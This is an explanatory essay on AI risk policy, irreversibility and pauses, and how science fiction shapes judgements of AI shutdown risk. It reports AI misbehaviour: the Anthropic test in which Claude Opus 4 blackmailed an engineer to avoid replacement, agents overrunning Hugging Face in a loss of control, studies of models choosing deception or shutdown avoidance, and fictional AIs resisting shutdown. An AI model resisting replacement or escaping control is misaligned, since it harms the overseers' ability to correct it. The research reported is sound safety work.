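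The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped the general promise to hold back even if other developers did not. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. One of the policy's thresholds, for models that people trust with extensive access to sensitive systems, now covers sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. This addition is useful because such sabotage might do no visible damage at the time. The threshold requires Anthropic to analyse and report on the risk, but the company itself judges whether its argument for continuing is good enough.

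The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets levels according to what a model can do. Whether harm is permanent matters in practice mainly in its security rules, which require stronger protection of the weights against theft when a model has more dangerous abilities. The framework has no separate grade for harm that cannot be repaired.

The American government's best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework advises organisations to assign responsibility for overriding, disengaging or deactivating a system that does not perform as intended, and to plan how to retire systems safely. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, it advises them to stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk.

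NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, so it gives irreversibility no separate weight. Its advice on deactivation would still make withdrawal easier in the example, which would reduce the need to wait. But the framework is voluntary, so an organisation that had not prepared for deactivation could release an irreversible system without breaking any rule in it.

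The AI Act is the only one of these documents in which reversibility alone can determine whether a company may go ahead, and only for one kind of test. Elsewhere, reversibility helps determine which risks a company studies or how quickly it reports them.

A framework could instead give extra weight to any harm that is hard to undo. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) classifies 66 types of harm and treats reversibility and duration as features that change the severity of each. Under this approach, disclosing a medical diagnosis would count for more than an equally distressing billing error that a clinic could correct.

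The economic models suggest that no single surcharge for irreversibility would suit every case. In the example, the same irreversible release is a mistake if waiting will reveal the flaw and a good choice if only use can reveal it. A developer would do better to write down what it expects to learn during a delay, how likely its tests are to find a problem, and what losses a withdrawal would cause. None of the frameworks described here requires all three.

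Thresholds based on deaths and damage may also miss changes that don't result from a single event. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change to society practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. A technology can cause such a change by becoming so embedded that people depend on it, or by altering incentives, as nuclear weapons did for the great powers. If hospitals gradually lost the ability to work without AI, there would be no single incident to report.

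### The argument that there is only one try

All of these calculations assume that somebody will be there in the second period to use what they have learned. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption for superintelligence. They argue that developers can test their methods of control only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and that the methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do so, because nobody will be left to correct a failure.

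Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and they cannot bring the probe back for repairs. Probes have failed even though their builders were careful and understood the physics. AI developers understand much less about how their systems work, and Yudkowsky and Soares think those systems may look for gaps in the developers' precautions.

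This argument is an objection to the case for learning by use in the earlier example. When only a release could reveal the flaw, an irreversible release was still worth making because the possible loss was 60. At a 20% risk, it is worth making only if the loss is below 90. If the flaw would kill everyone, almost any estimate of the loss is far above 90, and the knowledge gained from the release is worthless.

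The safety researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agreed that a failure with a sufficiently powerful system could be final, but accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that people cannot learn anything important from earlier failures. Weaker systems may deceive their developers or seek power in ways that do limited damage, and researchers can study these systems and test remedies.

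Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. Both companies recovered from the failure of control, and OpenAI changed its monitoring and training because of it, which is how learning from earlier tries is supposed to work. But the agents were not trying to prevent people from ever regaining control, so the lessons might not apply to a system that was.

Christiano's distinction seems right, and it shifts the disagreement to how closely the last systems that people can safely test will resemble the first ones they can't. Evidence could help to answer that question. If abilities grow in small steps, tests of each system will be a fairly good guide to the next. The tests would be misleading if abilities made a large jump, or if a system behaved well only until it was strong enough not to have to. Yudkowsky and Soares show how much is at stake if the first attempt fails, but that does not by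 itself make failure likely.

OpenAI's leaders have come to accept part of this concern. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, support limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", though they also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Such limits could stop developers before the point at which only one try remains, if someone could identify that point in advance.

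### Building the ability to recover

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, at a pace set by how quickly people and institutions can adapt. They argue that a system's power depends on what people allow it to do, not just on its intelligence, so society will have many chances to notice and correct problems rather than a single decisive try.

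Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it without knowing exactly what form it will take. Governments could protect whistleblowers, help the people who defend computer networks and public health to use AI, and require companies to report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such policies partly because most would be useful even if their forecast were wrong.

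They are much more critical of attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If only a handful of companies are allowed to develop it, everyone depends on the same few models, and a flaw in one of them could affect the whole economy. Competition and open models would spread that risk, but open models cannot be recalled if they turn out to be harmful.

Resilience changes the earlier calculation by making harm smaller or withdrawal easier. Backups that reduced the damage from 60 to 40 would make the irreversible release better than waiting. In one of Gans's examples, a library would have to invest in advance, stamping its existing historical records with dates that nobody can alter so that a forger could not later use AI to pass off an invented document as an old one. He also favours public funding for several approaches to building AI, so that there would be something to switch to if the dominant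 one turned out to be harmful.

In his model, when people can withdraw a technology and learn about it by using it, better protection against harm makes the learning less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid. A society that prepares well therefore has less reason to rush to adopt a technology just to find out what will happen.

Resilience is a convincing answer to most of the AI harms seen so far. Hugging Face rebuilt its systems and PocketOS got its data back because in both cases someone had kept something to recover from. Resilience doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their forecast to argue that extinction is unlikely. Someone who gives sudden superintelligence even a 5% chance could accept every policy they propose and still want limits on development.

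### When waiting is irreversible too

In the discussion so far, waiting has meant losing only the benefits of one period, but it can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter describes this problem in climate policy, where acting early may waste money that cannot be recovered, while waiting allows irreversible warming. Caution can then be a reason either to act early or to wait.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar case about AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligent system might cure diseases and slow ageing. People who die during a pause can't benefit from what comes after it, so their loss is as irreversible as any an AI system might cause. On many of his assumptions, a high risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for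 the people now alive.

In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full. Waiting brings the most information at that point, because researchers would have the actual system to study and would probably learn more in a month than they could from years of work on weaker ones.

He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. A long one might become hard to end, because governments would have to build institutions to enforce it, and officials and voters could come to see the ban as normal long after the reasons for it had gone.

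Even a moderate risk that the pause never ends can change the result in the example. Waiting is worth 8 if the pause ends on time. If there is a chance q that it never ends, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − q), which falls below the 6 from an irreversible release once q is above 25%. This result holds only if the possible loss is limited. With a loss of 200 instead of 60, the irreversible release would be worth −22, and even a permanent pause would be better.

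Bostrom's conclusion also depends on his decision to consider only the interests of people who already exist. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he concluded that if all possible future people count equally, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. People may therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how long a pause should last, because they differ on what they owe to future generations.

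The people deciding on a pause can at least make it easier to end by giving it an expiry date, saying in advance what evidence would justify lifting it early, and funding research meant to produce that evidence. Without such research, people would know no more at the end of the pause than at the start, which is the weakness the OECD chapter identifies.

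## Films, novels and the judgement of AI risk

Decisions to release, pause or stop an AI system depend partly on how likely people think a disaster is, and there is little data for estimating that likelihood. Many people first met the idea of a machine that resists being switched off in a film or a novel. Interviews suggest that such stories shape which futures people can picture, but there is much less evidence that they change what most people expect to happen.

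### Five shutdown scenes

In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." One engineer leaps for the switch, but lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut, so the builders lose their only means of control in the first minute. Chace reprints the ending in *Favourite relevant SF short story*.

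In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), shutting down an AI is difficult but possible. Two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL 9000, the computer that runs their spaceship, because it seems to have made a mistake. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the other, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and is able to shut HAL down because everything he needs to disconnect is in one room. He removes its memory units one at a time while it pleads with him to stop.

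In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain with its own power supply, so that no enemy can disable it. The same protections prevent its builders from shutting it down. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles to force them to restore it. Scientists later try to disarm the warheads in secret, but Colossus finds out, and it is still in charge when the film ends.

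In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager hacks into a military computer from his bedroom, as TWZ's *War Games, the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously* recounts. The computer starts a simulated nuclear war and then tries to launch real missiles. A general wants to unplug it, but an engineer warns that the missile silos would treat the loss of contact as a sign that headquarters had been destroyed, and would launch. The teenager prevents the launch by making the computer play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

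In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a defence network, decided in an instant to exterminate humanity. The 1991 sequel adds that when Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to shut it down, and it responded by starting a nuclear war.

In all five stories the danger comes from a single system, and a few people either stop it or fail to. The real cases of 2025 and 2026 were messier, with hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face after OpenAI's staff had seen no need to stop the tests, and customers campaigning to keep GPT-4o running. None of the stories includes a system that thousands of people have already downloaded.

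### What the public has picked up

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people chosen to represent the UK population, several years before ChatGPT was released. Those who had heard of AI read eight short statements about its future, four hopeful and four fearful. The one they labelled "uprising" was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". About 44% recognised this idea from the media or conversation. It concerned 45% and excited 7%, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% unlikely.

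These results do not show that films caused the worry. The statement does not mention a revolt, and people may have come across the idea in the news. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. A quarter mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues think may partly reflect how films portray AI. Slightly more people (51%) were concerned about machines replacing humans in jobs and relationships than about machines becoming more powerful.

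Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied how people use science fiction when they think about AI. They interviewed 60 Budapest students from outside science and technology, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." More than half found a bad future easier to describe than a good one. Their bad futures were stories of uprisings and machine dictatorships, while their good ones were mostly brief sketches of smart homes and helpful robots.

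Most students thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Those interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of using AI. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and mentioning a film does not prove that it influenced a student's views. A student who already feared losing control to machines might mention *The Matrix* only because the interviewer was sure to know it.

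Larger surveys have a similar problem. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that science fiction viewing helped predict attitudes to AI in a representative panel of Americans. This could be because films change viewers' attitudes or because people with certain attitudes choose to watch them. Negi (2026), who surveyed 151 Indian students about science fiction films and AI, recommends following people over time to find out which.

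### What experiments have found

Researchers can better test whether fiction changes people's views of AI by controlling what people see or think about first. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describe such an experiment in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Half the sample first answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, which would bring those stories to mind. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's answers.

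Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

The link between heavy viewing and opposition is only a correlation. The reminder's effect on heavy viewers is better evidence of a cause, because Young and Carpenter decided who saw the reminder. But they found the effect only among the keenest viewers, and a result from a small subgroup is more likely to be due to chance. The experiment also could not measure the effect of growing up with such films, since most people in both halves of the sample had probably done so.

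Reading a story can make people more worried, at least at first. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, whose team wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes and AI-designed chemical weapons. They wrote two versions for each danger, one of them about an individual victim. The team concluded that vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim, are the best way to increase concern. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one set in an imagined future. The team took the others from news reports. But people who are more concerned just after reading a story may not make a lasting change to how likely they think a disaster is.

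Fiction can also have effects its critics do not expect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but the experiments found no evidence that they reduced trust in politics.

Some of the newest experiments use factual writing instead of fiction. According to Neuroscience News, political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three such experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, showing some of them headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about present harms. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a group that read articles about severe, large-scale dangers. Experiments like these can measure how alarming news affects people, but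 not what people learn from a film they know is invented.

### Presidents, campaigners and researchers

The best-documented case of a film influencing AI-related policy is *WarGames*. Ronald Reagan described its plot to a room of officials and members of Congress on 8 June 1983, shortly after seeing it, according to MEL Magazine. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him "the problem is much worse than you think", according to an extract from Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* published by Barnes & Noble. Fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

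The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) is about foreign spies, terrorists and criminals who might intercept messages or break into computers. Officials had taken up the part of the film's plot about hacking, but the policy doesn't mention the film or any machine that acts on its own, as the film's computer does.

Specialists had to answer the question the film prompted, and a good reason to worry did not guarantee a good remedy. Donald Latham, the directive's main author, had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Kaplan (2016) explains that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's computers, including private ones. Congress later overrode the directive at the urging of Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who did not want a secret order to let a spy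 agency into Americans' affairs.

The evidence about Joe Biden is weaker. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in the months before he signed an executive order on AI. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with Biden, said that if the president had not been worried already, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

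Biden had also spent months discussing AI with scientists, executives and campaigners. He had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, and Boak and O'Brien link the order's emphasis on labelling AI-generated material to his concern about fakes. The order also required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government, which officials could have wanted regardless of the film. Reed's remark is an anecdote about a president who was already concerned, and it isn't enough to show whether the film changed anything in the order.

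For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their events. Elsewhere, Carpenter concludes that the campaigners were drawing on a fear the public already had, not creating one. The phrase "killer robots" seems to have affected media coverage of the campaign but did not change public opinion. Fiction may therefore influence which subjects get attention without changing people's opinions of them.

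Less is known about the people who build AI. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard have studied their reading in the project *What AI Researchers Read*, and Cave and colleagues recommend similar research with the public. Even a complete list of what researchers had read would not show how it affected their estimates of risk, because the same interests may draw people to both AI research and science fiction.

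Skynet was still a common reference in 2026. Charles used it in a headline about the AI Kill Switch Act, and The Next Web (2026) mentioned Reddit discussions of Skynet in a report on how Anthropic's models behave. Such references show that writers expect readers to recognise the name, but they are not evidence that Skynet influenced any official's decision.

### How a story can distort an estimate

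In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a likely error that he called good-story bias. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make a good story. Bostrom pointed out that films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, although that may be more likely than heroes fighting off an army of robots. A film in which staff answer an alarm and pause a system would be just as dull, so audiences seldom see a shutdown procedure that works.

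Eliezer Yudkowsky described a related error in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. A novel is not evidence of what would happen, because the novelist chose every event in it. People know this, but may still reason from the story as though it were a historical case. Yudkowsky wrote that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first response was a comparison with something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Even people who reject the film may start from it and ask how reality will differ, instead of considering the whole range of possibilities.

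Psychological research offers some support for both concerns. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), a review, concludes that fiction can affect which technological developments people think are most likely and how much weight they give to different risks.

An invented example shows how the same film can push estimates too high or too low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an advanced AI system will one day seriously resist being shut down, that one in five such systems would be military, and that one in ten of those would attack without warning. The chance of something like the *Terminator* plot is then 10% × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.2%. A viewer who finds the film convincing might put it at 5%, which is twenty-five times too high. Another viewer might find the plot ridiculous and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. That viewer is nearly right about the plot, but it accounts for only a fiftieth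 of the risk, which leaves a 9.8% chance that a system will seriously resist shutdown in some other way.

Vicsek and Pinter warn about this second mistake, suggesting that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like films. A few of their students had reacted against the gloom of science fiction by becoming more optimistic about AI. Many others put the worst outcomes a century or more away, which let them accept that the films had a point without feeling any need to act on it.

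Fiction can also make it look easy to switch a system off. Bowman needs only courage and a few minutes alone with HAL. According to Axios, President Trump described stopping an unruly machine as similarly easy: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Nobody has shown that he got this idea from a film. His description leaves out the work of finding the right buildings and dealing with their backup generators. "Answer", in which lightning fuses the switch, encourages the opposite mistake, because a reader who expects an off switch to fail has no reason to install one.

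### The case for using fiction

A story can still raise useful questions about real systems, however unlikely its plot. In *WarGames*, the silos will launch their missiles if the computer goes quiet. Engineers can ask whether any real system treats the loss of a signal as an attack. If one does, they need to change it before anyone tries to turn off the source of the signal. *Colossus* raises a similar question about systems so well protected against enemies that their owners can no longer stop them either.

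RAND's exercise on a rogue AI was also fiction. It was useful because the participants found out what they would lack in a crisis instead of arguing about whether the attack was realistic.

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) call for experiments on technologies that do not exist yet. They accept that such experiments face serious threats to their validity, because people may behave differently in imagined situations than in real ones. They consider restricting the method to certain kinds of technology and making the experiments more immersive. To study shutdown, researchers could give hospital managers a convincing simulation of a dangerous scheduling system and time how long they took to turn it off, which would provide better evidence about human hesitation than any film.

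Vicsek and Pinter think the trouble is partly a shortage of other stories. People who can describe a disaster in detail but a good outcome only vaguely may find it hard to argue for the good one. They recommend workshops in which people agree on a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. They add that the results will make little difference unless they reach people outside the workshops.

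### Stories in the training data

Science fiction may also affect AI systems directly, because language models learn from text that includes stories about machines turning on people. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in a fictional company where they could discover that someone planned to replace them. Some threatened to reveal an engineer's secrets unless he dropped the plan. According to Silicon Canals, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96% of the time in one version of the test, though the researchers had designed that version to encourage blackmail.

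In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). The company's researchers were more cautious in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), where they attributed the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and had not prepared the model to act with tools. They think the model therefore fell back on its earlier expectations of how an AI behaves, which it "most likely learned" from science fiction.

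Two findings fit this explanation. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In addition, training on documents about Anthropic's intended values for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the training could have worked even if this explanation is wrong. In October Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause.

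In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by training four small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Some dilemmas resembled situations in the text the researchers had added, and others did not.

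| Training text | Misaligned choices in dilemmas like those in the added text | Misaligned choices in other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI clearly affected these models, but the experiment does not separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing. Tice and colleagues removed factual writing as well as stories, and the examples they added included imitation research papers and news reports, so warnings about dangerous AI may contribute to the problem as much as novels do. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing most writing about AI, so developers have little reason to keep science fiction out of their training data.

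The harm from the bad examples disappeared after all four models went through the same further training in helpfulness and safety. The model that had read extra bad examples then made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. The good examples still helped after this training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The models chose between two written options, so the results are only a rough guide to how a large model would act with real tools.

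A model may learn bad behaviour even from stories without machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that took on the traits of human characters after training on stories about them. In some stories, the characters' preferences appeared only in descriptions of their body language, but the models still put those preferences into words. A developer who removed every rebellious robot from the training data would still have to consider what a model might learn from human characters.
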